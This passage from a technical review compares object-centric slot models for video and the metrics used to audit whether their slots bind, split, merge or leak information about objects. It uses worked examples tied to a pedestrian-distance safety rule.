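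| Car and pedestrian in separate slots, each with half the background | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

In the third row, the model puts the pedestrian in a slot with 50 background pixels but still gets a perfect FG-ARI score. FG-ARI excludes background pixels, and among the rest, the car's are all in one slot and the pedestrian's are all in another. This may be the worst outcome in the table for the two-metre rule, because a class readout will probably label the pedestrian's slot "no object".

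The first two rows show how strongly FG-ARI depends on object size. Halving the car lowers the score by 0.59 and halving the pedestrian lowers it by 0.05, because the car has 780 pairs of pixels and the pedestrian has 45. mBO weights both objects equally, so it is 0.75 in both cases.

But mBO is still an average. From the third row to the last, the pedestrian's overlap improves from 0.17 to 0.29, but mBO falls from 0.58 to 0.45 because the car's mask is looser. In a frame with ten objects, a model that covers nine with an overlap of 0.9 and misses the tenth completely scores 0.81, slightly more than a model that covers all ten at 0.8.

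### Blind spots in published scores

These effects also appear in published results. In *ClevrTex* (2021), Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht tested Slot Attention on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes of simple solids. The model averaged 95.9% on FG-ARI but only 36.6% on mean IoU. Mean IoU is similar to mBO, but it allows each slot to match only one object, and here it also counted the background. Slots that follow the objects but also spread over the background, as in the table's last row, would produce this pattern. The mean IoU also had a standard deviation of 24.8 points over three training runs. Published averages for a design may therefore be far off for a particular trained model, so an auditor has to score the one that will be used.

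When an image contains only one object, FG-ARI gives a single slot covering the whole image a score of 1 by convention, but gives a model 0 if it puts even one of the object's pixels in a different slot. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues found that one mask over the entire image scored 49.9% on the Pascal photographs, twice the score of the best real model. A single mask scores 0 on images with two or more objects, so about half of the images probably contained one object. On MOVi-C, cutting every frame into 11 fixed blocks scored 42.7%, nearly as much as Slot Attention's 43.8%. mBO separated them better, with 19.5% for the blocks and 26.2% for Slot Attention. Scoring a fixed pattern alongside the model takes little extra work and shows how much of a score requires no knowledge of the scene.

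Researchers disagree about whether FG-ARI favours models that merge objects or models that split them. *When Slots Compete* (2026) leaves the score out because it favours merging. The paper's method for combining overlapping slots raised FG-ARI from 32% to 64% on one rendered dataset, and the paper cites this as an example of how the score can mislead. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues found the opposite in one case, where the version of their model that visibly broke animals into pieces had the higher FG-ARI. Both can happen because the result depends mostly on what the model does with the largest objects.

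*The Background Also Matters* (2023) proposes a fix called all-ARI, which includes the background pixels as one more object. In the 100-pixel example, all-ARI is 0.83 when the car is split, 0.80 when the pedestrian is lost in the background and 0.84 when the car and pedestrian share a slot. It penalises the lost pedestrian, but the background supplies most of the pixel pairs, so the three failures all get similarly high scores.

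### Scores for whole videos

A per-frame score rates each frame separately and then averages the results. A video score treats all the frames as one large image, as *TSA* (2026) explains, so slot 2 in the first frame and slot 2 in the last frame count as the same group. It therefore also penalises identity switches.

Suppose the 100-pixel scene lasts two frames. The model outlines both objects perfectly in each frame, but the car and pedestrian swap slots between frames. The per-frame scores are all 1. Over the whole video, FG-ARI is about 0 and mBO is 0.31.

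The penalty depends on when the switch happens. In a ten-frame version, one switch halfway through brings FG-ARI to about 0, while one switch just before the last frame leaves it at 0.61. An auditor therefore can't infer the number of switches from a video score.

Models can rank differently depending on the metric and on whether it is computed per frame or over whole videos. On MOVi-C, Manasyan and colleagues measured a per-frame FG-ARI of 75.5% for VideoSAUR and 75.1% for their own SlotContrast. Over whole videos, SlotContrast led by 69.3% to 64.8%, which suggests that its slots followed the same objects more consistently. SlotContrast's masks were less sharp, and it scored lower on video mBO, with 32.7% to VideoSAUR's 38.9%.

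### Counting errors one by one

Researchers who work on object tracking count individual errors, and their measures carry over to slots. Weis, Chitta and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences*, applied them to several models that learn objects from video without labels. A slot matches an object if their IoU is above 0.5. At most one slot can pass this test for a given object, because it has to cover more than half of the object's pixels. After removing the background's masks, they counted three errors:

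- A **miss** is a labelled object that no slot matches in a frame.
- A **false positive** is a slot that matches no object.
- An **identity switch** occurs when an object's matching slot differs from the one that matched it before.

Neither FG-ARI nor mBO penalises false positives on the background. If a model splits an empty road across six extra slots but outlines every object correctly, both scores are 1. A class readout could still label one of those slots a person and make the car brake unnecessarily.

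Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) combines the three counts, summed over all frames:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false positives + identity switches) / labelled objects

MOTA weights misses, false positives and identity switches equally, which is wrong for most safety rules. On rendered videos of a room, Weis and colleagues measured a MOTA of 74.6% for a model called SCALOR and 65.4% for one called OP3. However, SCALOR missed 22.1% of the objects and OP3 only 8.2%. OP3 scored lower because its false positives came to 25.3% of the number of objects, compared with 3.3% for SCALOR. For the two-metre rule, OP3's errors are probably preferable, because a miss leaves a person unprotected and a false positive usually causes only unnecessary braking. An auditor should report the three error counts separately.

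Identity switches are easier to judge per minute of footage than as a percentage. The best models on one of Weis and colleagues' datasets had a switch rate of 0.2%, counting each object once per frame. At 25 frames per second with ten objects in view, that rate would mean 30 switches a minute.

*HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) defines two measures of how much of an object's history a slot retains, which a count of switches doesn't show. To calculate one of them, association recall, we take each frame in which a slot matches an object, find the share of the object's frames in which that same slot matches it, and average these shares. If slot 2 matches a pedestrian for 60 frames and slot 4 for the remaining 40, association recall is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

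Association precision is the share of a slot's frames in which it held a given object. It catches an error that counting switches misses. Suppose slot 2 holds a pedestrian until he walks out of view, then holds a cyclist who has just arrived. Neither person has changed slots, so the switch count is zero, but a rule about "the pedestrian who stepped out" now applies to the cyclist. A model with a fixed number of slots has to reuse them, so the auditor also needs to check whether the specification can detect reuse.

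Luiten and colleagues note that the right measure depends on the use. A driver-assistance system has to detect every pedestrian, while predicting short-term movement depends on tracks that don't mix objects. A world model used to check a distance rule needs both.

### Counting splits and mergers

A miss can mean that the model split the object, merged it with another or absorbed it into the background, and each fault has a different remedy. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) proposes separate measures for splitting and merging. Its measure for merging, the degree of under-fragmentation, is the average number of labelled objects per matched slot, where a match requires an IoU above a chosen threshold. The ideal value is 1.

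This measure can miss the mergers that matter most for safety. In the 100-pixel example, the slot shared by the car and pedestrian has an IoU of 0.8 with the car and 0.2 with the pedestrian. At any threshold from 0.2 up to 0.8, the slot matches only the car, and the measure's value is a perfect 1. At a threshold of 0.5 or more, no slot can match two objects, because two objects can't each fill more than half of its mask.

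Counting the share of each object's pixels that a slot holds avoids this problem. One workable set of definitions is:

- An object is **split** if at least two slots each hold 20% or more of its pixels.
- An object is **merged** if the slot that holds most of it also holds most of another object.
- An object is **absorbed** if the slot that holds most of it consists mainly of background.

These definitions correctly label the split car, the shared slot and the lost pedestrian in the example. The 20% limit is a judgement, so the auditor should also report the counts at 10% and 30%.

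### Size, class and the worst case

Recall is the share of labelled objects that some slot matches. A single figure for all objects can hide poor recall on some kinds of object. If a test set contains 900 cars and 100 pedestrians, and the model finds 99% of the cars but only 60% of the pedestrians, its overall recall is 95%. Reporting recall by class and size shows such gaps. Size matters because slot models tend to group small objects together or absorb them into the background, as Kakogeorgiou and colleagues observed in photographs.

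Small objects can also fail the test because the masks are coarse. Suppose each mask cell covers 16 × 16 pixels and a distant pedestrian is 12 pixels wide and 24 tall. If the pedestrian fits inside two cells, a mask of those two cells has an IoU of 288/512, or 0.56, and passes. If the pedestrian's height spans three cells, a mask of those three has an IoU of 0.38 and counts as a miss, even though the slot may hold the whole person and little else. Reporting recall at several thresholds helps distinguish coarse masks from people no slot has captured.

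The auditor should also report the worst cases. Tracking researchers call an object "mostly lost" if a tracker follows it correctly in less than 20% of its frames, according to *Deep Learning in Video Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), and someone should review the footage of every mostly lost person. The auditor should also report the longest unbroken gap for each person. If the model misses a person in 5% of the frames in a minute of video at 25 frames per second, it misses them in 75 frames. Each gap lasts only a twenty-fifth of a second if those frames are scattered, but if they are consecutive, the gap lasts three seconds, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel about 40 metres.

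The auditor also has to repeat these measurements on rollouts. Manasyan and colleagues did this for FG-ARI and mBO by decoding predicted slots into masks and comparing those with the labelled masks of the later frames. For a model such as GOLeWM, which predicts no masks, the auditor can only compare the readouts' predicted positions and classes with the labels.

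## Where slots split or merge objects in real footage, and the attempted repairs

YouTube-VIS is a collection of everyday web videos in which people have outlined the objects. On these videos, SlotContrast gives only 24.9% of labelled objects a slot that overlaps them with an IoU of at least 0.5, according to *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*. The paper's own model, designed to stop objects from splitting, reaches 30.3%. Loose masks explain some of the misses, but even at a threshold of 0.3, the two models match only 48.0% and 52.2% of objects. Many of the rest are probably split between slots or share a slot with something else.

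### Why spare slots split objects

In the two-slot example from Slot Attention, a third slot that started close to slot 1 ended up sharing the car's patches with it. The reconstruction loss doesn't penalise this because both slots end up close to (1, 0), so half of one plus half of the other rebuilds a car patch almost perfectly, as a single slot did.

On real images, splitting an object between slots usually lowers the loss, because the object's patches differ. Suppose the car's windscreen has features (1, 0.2) and its wheel (1, −0.2), and a slot can rebuild only the average of its patches. One slot for the whole car then has a squared error of 0.04 on each patch, while two slots, one for each part, have no error. Training therefore pushes a model to use every slot. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* shows videos in which SlotContrast divides a person into head, torso and arm.

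In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the number of slots on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. They trained DINOSAUR, the model that rebuilds pretrained features, once with 7 slots and once with 35. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* ran a similar test with SlotContrast on MOVi-C's rendered videos.

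| Model and data | Slots | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR on COCO | 7 | 39.9 | 28.0 |
| DINOSAUR on COCO | 35 | 20.3 | 22.9 |
| SlotContrast on MOVi-C | 7 | 74.9 | 27.9 |
| SlotContrast on MOVi-C | 11 | 69.3 | 32.7 |
| SlotContrast on MOVi-C | 15 | 61.8 | 31.2 |

The MOVi-C rows show that FG-ARI can be a misleading way to choose a slot budget. Scenes in MOVi-C have up to ten objects, so seven slots can't give each object its own slot in the busiest scenes. Seven slots still got the highest FG-ARI but the lowest mBO, which weights small and large objects equally.

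Extra slots can also help. On PACO, a dataset that labels both objects and their parts, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that going from 7 to 35 slots raised DINOSAUR's mBO for whole objects from 18.2 to 23.1. This is possibly because PACO labels more small objects, which seven slots would merge with their surroundings, but the experiment doesn't test this. The best number of slots seems to depend on which objects the labels cover, which in an audit are the objects in the safety rule.

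Task performance again reveals little about binding. A language model that wrote captions from the COCO slots scored 99.3 on a standard caption metric with 7 slots and 99.2 with 35, although FG-ARI was half as high with 35.

Training on video can also cause splits. Losses like the one in SlotContrast favor slots that barely change, even when the objects they represent move. Wei, Nejjar and Fink (2026), in *Rethinking Object-Centric Representations for Video Dynamics Modeling*, argue that this pushes slots toward things that don't move, such as the background, and that foreground objects then break into pieces or swap slots.

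### Why two objects end up in one slot

Merging can happen even with enough slots for every object, because the loss depends on how much features differ, not on the number of objects. Suppose the car above shares the scene with two pedestrians, whose features are (0, 1) and (0.1, 1), and the model has three slots. Giving each object its own slot leaves a total squared error of 0.08, all of it from the car. Splitting the car across two slots and merging the pedestrians into one leaves an error of 0.005, so training would favour this second division.

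Pretrained features probably make this common, since they often differ less between two people than between a person and a car. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dual-State Slot Attention* that DINOv2 features, which most of the models in this section use, may not distinguish objects that look alike or are largely hidden.

Coarse features also cause mergers. Aydemir, Xie and Güney report in *Self-supervised Object-Centric Learning for Videos* that nearby objects can fall into the same patch and so into the same slot. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* attributes part of its difficulty with small objects to feature maps of 24 × 24 cells. In a street camera image 1,920 pixels wide, each cell would be 80 pixels wide, enough for two distant pedestrians side by side.

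A merger can also start when an object disappears from view. Tran and colleagues trace this to the averaging step of Slot Attention, which divides each slot's shares of the patches by their total. Suppose a car covers ten patches and hides a pedestrian. The car's slot has a 95% share of each patch, and the pedestrian's slot has the remaining 5%. After the division, both slots give every patch a weight of 0.1, so the pedestrian's slot absorbs the car's features as strongly as the car's own slot does.

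*TSA* shows a similar failure in a video of a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. The kayaker's slot moves to the hull, and when the kayaker reappears, a different slot represents them. A rule about the kayaker that is tied to the original slot would then apply to the boat.

### What counts as one object

Sometimes there is no single correct way to divide a scene into objects. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues note that a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or many small surfaces. A reconstruction loss doesn't specify which division people want, whether of a chair or of a pedestrian with a pram.

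One response is to represent both objects and parts. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues built a top-down model, which finds objects and then runs Slot Attention again inside each one, and a bottom-up model, which finds parts and then groups them. At an IoU of 0.5, the top-down model matched only 2.2% of the parts that people had labelled in PACO, and the bottom-up model matched 1.7%. When a model found both a part and the object it belonged to, it linked them correctly at least 96% of the time, but these cases covered fewer than 1% of labelled parts. The object masks were no better than those of DINOSAUR with seven slots.

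They conclude that a model probably can't learn object boundaries from still images alone, and suggest adding motion, language or some human labels. Kipf and colleagues used such labels when they drew boxes in a video's first frame.

### Joining similar slots

SOLV, Aydemir and colleagues' model, repairs splits by combining similar slots. It measures the cosine similarity of every pair of slots, groups those that are close enough, and replaces each group with its average. It also does this during training, just before the decoder rebuilds the features, so the number of slots can vary from frame to frame.

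On 300 YouTube-VIS videos, joining slots raised FG-ARI from 22.6 to 29.1 for a model with eight slots and from 20.2 to 27.9 for one with twelve, removing much of the drop in score caused by having too many slots. But in a stripped-down version of SOLV, joining slots raised mean IoU only from 37.8 to 38.2, so Aydemir and colleagues conclude that splitting wasn't that version's main problem.

Similarity is an unreliable sign that two slots hold the same object. The slots for two pedestrians in dark coats may be more alike than the slots for one pedestrian's head and legs, and SOLV could then merge the two people. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* points out that a loss like SlotContrast's pushes different slots apart, so the slots for two halves of one object may no longer be similar enough to merge. *TSA* adds that methods of this kind use what is currently visible to judge which slots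 are redundant. They can therefore discard the slot of a person who is temporarily hidden.

### Adding slots gradually

SlotCurri, the method in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*, is designed to prevent splits. It starts training SlotContrast with only two slots and, on YouTube-VIS, increases the number to three after 10% of training and to seven after 25%. With two slots, the model has to learn broad regions, and patches that are already grouped together are harder to separate when slots are added.

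SlotCurri adds the new slots where reconstruction is worst. For each slot k, it adds up the reconstruction error over the whole video, weighted by the slot's mask:

δₖ = Σ maskₖ × error

It then distributes the new slots in proportion to δ. Suppose three slots account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the error, and the method is adding four more. The exact allocation is 2, 1.2 and 0.8, which the method rounds to 2, 1 and 1. Each new slot starts as a copy of its parent plus random noise, so that it will represent a different part of the same region.

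The method also includes a loss that sharpens boundaries and a second pass through the video in reverse, which improves the slots in early frames. Adding the components one at a time gave these FG-ARI scores on YouTube-VIS:

| Version | FG-ARI |
|---|---|
| SlotContrast, retrained by SlotCurri's developers | 36.1 |
| Slots added gradually, with random starting values | 38.8 |
| Slots added gradually where the error is highest | 42.6 |
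| The same, with the boundary loss | 43.6 |
| The same, with the reverse pass | 44.8 |

The final score is 6.8 points above SlotContrast's published 38.0. The average number of slots per detected object fell from 1.38 to 1.26. The full reverse pass needs the end of the video, so it can't run on live video, but reversing through three frames at a time still scored 43.9.

Another test supports the idea that splits form early in training. A schedule that also ended at seven slots but added most of them in the first expansion scored only 38.2, so the damage depends on when slots are added as well as how many there are.

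SlotCurri still handles small objects poorly. Because δ is a slot's total error, a large car with moderate errors gets more new slots than a distant pedestrian that the model reconstructs badly. Dividing δ by the slot's area would remove this bias, but it lowered FG-ARI to 40.4 and often separated people's heads from their torsos. On MOVi-E, which has up to 23 objects per scene, SlotCurri improved FG-ARI by only 0.8 points, and mBO fell by 0.3. According to the paper, this is because the main problem on MOVi-E is merging, which SlotCurri wasn't built to fix.

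### Letting the number of slots vary

A fixed number of slots is often wrong for a given image, so *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) varies the number from image to image. An earlier method, AdaSlot, penalised each slot in use, but that penalty conflicts with the reconstruction loss. In the *QASA* paper's examples, AdaSlot mostly divided photographs into coarse blobs.

QASA selects slots by quality instead. A slot wins a patch if it has the largest share of it, and its quality is the fraction of its attention that falls on patches it wins:

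Qₖ = attention of slot k on the patches it wins / total attention of slot k

A slot with a 0.9 share of each of ten patches it wins and a 0.1 share of each of ten it loses has a quality of 9/10. If two slots divide a car almost evenly and each narrowly wins half the patches, both have a quality of about 0.5.

During training, the method selects slots in order of quality, skipping any whose attention falls mostly on patches that the selected slots already cover. It stops once the selected slots cover 80% of the image, and only these slots contribute substantially to the reconstruction. After training, all slots compete for patches as usual, and any that get none are unused.

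With 33 slots available on COCO, this selection raised mBO from 25.5 to 36.7. SPOT, a strong model with a fixed number of slots, scored 35.0. QASA scored slightly below SPOT on MOVi-C (46.9 to 47.3) and MOVi-E (39.1 to 40.1). Its score depends much less on the maximum number of slots, falling only 0.4 points when the maximum on MOVi-E was raised from 30 to 64.

The 80% rule could be a problem for a safety check because a distant pedestrian fills far less than 20% of an image, so the model may never need a slot for one during training. Ouyang and colleagues also tested only still images, so their results don't show whether varying the number of slots makes objects change slots more often.

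STAITUS, a video model by Wei and colleagues, uses a gate to adjust the number of active slots to suit the scene. It also stores an object's appearance separately from its position and size, and applies the consistency loss only to appearance, so the loss no longer penalizes movement. Wei and colleagues report substantially better segmentation and tracking than earlier models. In *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) object that the separation is incomplete because the pretrained features used for appearance also contain position information.

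### Separating identity from appearance

Dual-State Slot Attention, from Tran and colleagues, gives each slot two vectors. The local state describes what the object looks like in the current frame. The identity state changes more slowly and has its own consistency loss. A small recurrent network updates the identity state from the local state, but training blocks the identity losses from altering the local state, so only the reconstruction loss trains the local state.

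The model also corrects the averaging step that lets a hidden object's slot fill with something else. It multiplies each weight by the square root of the slot's original share. In the example of the car hiding a pedestrian, the car's slot receives 97% of its full update (√0.95), while the pedestrian's slot receives only 22% (√0.05).

On YouTube-VIS, the model reached an FG-ARI of 70.1 and an mBO of 45.8, while the best earlier results in the same comparison were 63.0 and 39.4. On MOVi-C, the separate states alone raised FG-ARI from 65.5 to 70.2, the new weighting alone lowered it to 57.6, and both changes together gave 67.6. The weighting greatly improved the version of the score that includes the background, so it seems to have made the model better at segmenting the background but worse at segmenting objects. Tran and colleagues say that long occlusions remain unsolved, and the number of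 slots is still fixed.

Two other models address hidden objects more directly. *TSA* learns an activation score between 0 and 1 for each slot. When the score is near 0, the slot keeps its old contents and is not used to reconstruct the frame. Paudel and colleagues' iSEE compares the attention a slot receives with the most it has received earlier in the video. If attention drops sharply, the model freezes the object's appearance and keeps estimating its position. It learns to estimate these positions from where hidden objects reappear.

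Paudel and colleagues tested iSEE on rendered scenes in which objects pass behind one another or disappear under cones. After an occlusion, iSEE returned the object to its original slot 86% of the time, compared with 32% for SlotContrast. With SlotContrast, a rule such as "wait until the pedestrian who stepped out has left the road" would therefore be checked against the wrong slot after about two-thirds of occlusions, at least in scenes like these.

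### Comparing the scores

SemanticSlots, introduced by Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) in *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, has the highest published scores on YouTube-VIS. They argue that most decoders force a slot to store its object's position. Their Transformer decoder also receives the current frame's features, so it can use a slot as a description of an object and find the match in the frame. Each cell of the table gives FG-ARI, then mBO.

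| Test set-up | Model | YouTube-VIS | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotCurri's tests | VideoSAUR | 28.9 / 26.3 | 64.8 / 38.9 | 73.9 / 35.6 |
| SlotCurri's tests | SlotContrast | 38.0 / 33.7 | 69.3 / 32.7 | 82.9 / 29.2 |
| SlotCurri's tests | SlotCurri | 44.8 / 35.5 | 77.6 / 32.8 | 83.7 / 28.9 |
| High-quality YouTube-VIS | VideoSAUR | 48.9 / 31.4 | 53.3 / 16.1 | – |
| High-quality YouTube-VIS | SlotContrast | 48.8 / 34.5 | 59.9 / 27.7 | – |
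| High-quality YouTube-VIS | Dual-State Slot Attention | 70.1 / 45.8 | 67.6 / 29.9 | – |
| High-quality YouTube-VIS | SemanticSlots | 77.5 / 62.8 | 66.8 / 36.4 | – |
| 300 videos from YouTube-VIS 2019; MOVi-E frame by frame | SOLV | 29.1 / – | – | 80.8 / – |
| Still images | QASA | – | – / 46.9 | – / 39.1 |

Scores from different set-ups aren't comparable. SlotContrast gets 38.0 on YouTube-VIS in one set-up and 48.8 in another, and that difference is larger than SlotCurri's whole improvement. VideoSAUR's mBO on MOVi-C is 38.9 or 16.1, depending on who tested it. The set-ups differ in the version of YouTube-VIS, the image resolution and the pretrained network. Tran and colleagues used 256 × 256 pixel images, while SlotCurri's tests on YouTube-VIS used 518 × 518. Even within the high-quality group, SemanticSlots used a larger pretrained network than Dual-State Slot Attention.

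The decoder seems to account for most of SemanticSlots' lead. When Sabri and colleagues added the decoder to VideoSAUR, its mBO on YouTube-VIS rose to 59.8. In another test, they computed slots from a video's first frame and reused them unchanged for the next 36 frames, and mBO fell by only 1.4%.

This design has two drawbacks for an audit. First, it can confuse identical objects, as Sabri and colleagues acknowledge. Seitzer and colleagues had already found that a Transformer decoder tends to put objects of the same category into one slot. Second, if slots don't record where objects are, a distance readout has to take positions from the masks, which the decoder finds by searching the current image. A rollout has no current image, so a world model built on these slots would need to store and predict positions separately.

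Scores also tend to fall when a model predicts slots instead of extracting them from a frame. SlotCurri's FG-ARI on YouTube-VIS is 44.8 for slots extracted from real frames and 31.4 for predicted slots. For Dual-State Slot Attention, the figures are 70.1 and 52.3. The tests on predicted slots may cover different frames, so the two scores for each model are only roughly comparable, but the lower ones are the relevant ones for auditing a world model.

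None of the scores in the table distinguishes splits from mergers. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* treats its rise in FG-ARI as direct evidence of fewer splits, but fewer mergers would also raise the score. The paper's count of slots per object is better evidence, though it excludes every object that no slot detected.

The paper's measure of merging, the number of objects per slot, is harder to interpret. The reported value fell from 1.21 to 1.18 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but no slot can match two objects in one frame at that threshold, so the definition as printed should give almost exactly 1. The calculation may have pooled several frames, in which case it would also count slots that moved from one object to another.

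Tran et al., Sabri et al., and Ouyang et al. report only combined scores in their main comparisons. This matters most for SemanticSlots, which tends to use fewer slots than it has. Sabri et al. attribute its clean backgrounds to this, but a model that uses fewer slots may also be merging people, and the published scores can't rule that out.

### How cluttered the test footage is

Most of this footage shows far fewer objects than a busy street. Models usually have seven slots on YouTube-VIS, enough for six objects and a background. MOVi-C scenes contain 3 to 10 objects and MOVi-E scenes contain 11 to 23, but both datasets are computer-rendered, and their clips last only 24 frames. COCO images have up to 32 labelled regions, but they are still photographs.

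*TSA* includes a harder test on OVIS, a set of long, crowded videos in which objects often disappear and return. It reports large improvements on long videos with heavy occlusion and also uses tracking measures such as HOTA.

There is less evidence from driving. SAVi++, a successor to SAVi, was an early attempt to use slots on real driving scenes, and its training also relied on sparse depth measurements from a laser scanner. Paudel and colleagues include KITTI, the driving dataset behind the cyclist example, and give their model 15 slots for it. Their KITTI test of whether a slot recovers its object after an occlusion covers only cars, so it leaves out the pedestrians whom the two-metre rule is meant to protect. SlotCurri, Dual-State Slot Attention, SemanticSlots, *TSA* and iSEE used no dataset dedicated to first-person video from a person or robot.

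## How to test what information one slot holds

A slot's mask shows which parts of the image the slot drew from, but not what its vector encodes. Position and class readouts take the vector as input, so an auditor has to test the vector separately, even when the mask outlines an object exactly.

Information about a neighbouring object can enter a slot in at least two ways. A pretrained network such as DINO mixes information from across the image into every patch's features, so a patch of a pedestrian's coat may contain some information about a nearby car. The softmax in Slot Attention also gives each slot a nonzero share of every patch, so each slot takes in a little information from patches that show other objects.

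The third way needs no overlap between the slot's mask and the object. Suppose a car covers 10 of an image's 100 patches, a background slot covers the other 90, and the slot's vector includes the average position of its patches. The positions of all 100 patches, measured from the centre of the image, average to zero. If the car's average position is 9 patches to the right of the centre, the background's must be 1 patch to the left. Multiplying the background's average by −9 therefore gives the car's position.

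### Probing one slot at a time

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a known quantity, such as an object's position, from a frozen representation. Donninelli and Panizon probed each slot of GOLeWM on PushT, where the simulator supplies the true positions. They fitted linear probes on 2,800 frames and tested them on another 1,200. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values in one training run.

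| What the slot's mask covers | Pusher's position | Block's position | Block's angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.526 |
| Block | 0.688 | 0.999 | 0.934 |
| Part of the block | 0.915 | 0.963 | 0.677 |
| Background | 0.676 | 0.884 | 0.397 |

The pusher's slot gives the pusher's position almost perfectly, but it also gives a rough position for the block. The correlation for the block is 0.873, so the typical error is √(1 − 0.873²), or about 49% of the spread in the block's positions. With the block's own slot, the typical error is about 4% of that spread.

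More surprisingly, the background slot, which is nearly constant and has less than 0.01% of the four slots' total variance, predicts the block's position slightly better than the pusher's slot does. Correlation ignores scale, so tiny variations count as much as large ones. The averaging effect described above could produce this result.

When Donninelli and Panizon used a small neural network as the probe, the background slot's correlations rose to 0.966 for the pusher and 0.986 for the block. Some of that rise may be due to scale. A linear probe needs large coefficients to read a nearly constant slot, but theirs took raw inputs and penalised large coefficients, while the network took rescaled inputs. An auditor should therefore rescale every slot before probing it and try more than one kind of probe. The auditor should also test on new footage, because the test frames in this study came from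 the world model's training data.

Some older tests could miss a leak like this. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) describes the goal as a one-to-one matching of objects and slots. *Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) measures something similar by joining all the slots into one vector, predicting each object's coordinates from it and calculating how much each slot contributed. But a probe with access to every slot can get the block's position from the block's slot without using the weaker copy in the background slot. The background slot would then seem to hold no information about the block's position, a problem that probing each slot separately avoids.

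### Leakage or correlation

The pusher stays close to the block for much of the task, so even a slot that held only the pusher's position would score above zero on the block.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a definition that separates leakage from correlation. It concerns models that predict human concepts, such as "black wings", on the way to an answer, but it carries over to slots. Slot i leaks information about object j if

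I(slotᵢ; objectⱼ) > I(objectᵢ; objectⱼ),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The right-hand side is the baseline. To estimate it, an auditor can fit the same kind of probe to the pusher's true state instead of its slot, and see how well that predicts the block's position. Only a score above this baseline indicates leakage.

Donninelli and Panizon don't report how well the pusher's true position predicts the block's position, but their results allow a rough estimate. The block's slot gives the block's position almost perfectly, so it should predict the pusher's position at least about as well as the block's true position would, yet it reaches only 0.688. A simple correlation is the same in both directions, so a linear prediction of the block's position from the pusher's true position should also reach about 0.69 at most. The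 pusher's slot predicts the block's position with a score of 0.873, which suggests that information about the block leaks into it. This isn't conclusive, because the slot may encode the pusher's position in a nonlinear form that predicts the block's position better than a linear prediction from the true position can.

Two other results are harder to explain by correlation between the objects' positions. In another PushT run, which had the best planning success of the three, a single slot had a correlation of 0.996 with the pusher's position and 0.998 with the block's. In Two-Room, only the agent moves, so no other object's position can stand in for it. The slot that did not follow the agent still gave the agent's position with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95 in three runs.

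A simulator allows a cleaner control. The auditor places the pusher and the block independently at random, encodes the images and fits new probes. The baseline is then zero, so any score reliably above zero for the wrong object is leakage. On a real street, the auditor can't place people and cars at random and has to estimate the baseline.

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, build a baseline into their slot identifiability score. In simplified form, it is

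score = (own − base) / (1 − base) − max(0, (other − base) / (1 − base)).

Here "own" is the share of variation in a slot's own object that a probe can predict from the slot, "other" is the same share for the next-best object, and "base" is the share of one object's variation that another object's true state predicts. A perfect slot scores 1. For the pusher's slot in PushT, squaring the correlations gives rough values of 0.998 for "own", 0.76 for "other" and 0.47 for "base". The first term is then about 1, the second about 0.55, and the score about 0.45.

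Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. If the labelled concepts omit something the task requires, extra information can keep the model accurate, and people can still correct its concepts. Similarly, in a world model, a pedestrian's slot that also records an approaching car may better predict that the pedestrian will step back. But the same information lets a position readout use the car as a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage shortcuts, but regards them as a general problem of neural networks. The question for the two-metre rule is whether the readout uses the leaked information, which probes can't answer because they show only that the information is available.

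### Which slots an answer depends on

Singh and colleagues designed a metric that accounts for which slots a model uses. They connected several slot models to a language model, which learned to use the slots to answer questions about images. They tested this setup on 10,000 questions, each with masks of the objects needed to answer it.

A slot model can have two kinds of fragmentation. In localization fragmentation, the model captures what an object is, but its masks fit the object poorly. In representation fragmentation, several slots encode one object, so a correct answer about the object may come from a slot whose mask does not cover it.

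Grounded accuracy (G-Acc) detects the first fault. A correct answer earns the overlap between the predicted and true masks, measured by IoU, and a wrong answer earns nothing:

G-Acc = (1/N) Σ 1(answer correct) × IoU(predicted mask, true mask)

Attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA) also detects the second. It uses only the K slots with the most influence on the answer, where K is the number of objects in the question's true mask:

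AwGA = (1/N) Σ 1(answer correct) × IoU(masks of the top K slots, true mask)

Suppose a model correctly answers a question about the colour of a pedestrian's coat. The pedestrian's slot has an overlap of 0.8 with the true mask, but the background slot, with an overlap of 0.05, has the most influence on the answer. The answer scores 0.8 under G-Acc and 0.05 under AwGA.

The best model, mFRESA, learns by rebuilding pixels, pretrained features and edge patterns together. With Phi-2 as the language model, it answered 67.6% of questions correctly, with a G-Acc of 39.2% and an AwGA of 13.9%. Dividing each score by the share of correct answers gives an average overlap of 58% for the predicted masks and 21% for the most influential slots. All eight slot models had an AwGA between 11.5% and 13.9%. Using a larger language model, Qwen2-7B, raised mFRESA's AwGA only to 15.9%.

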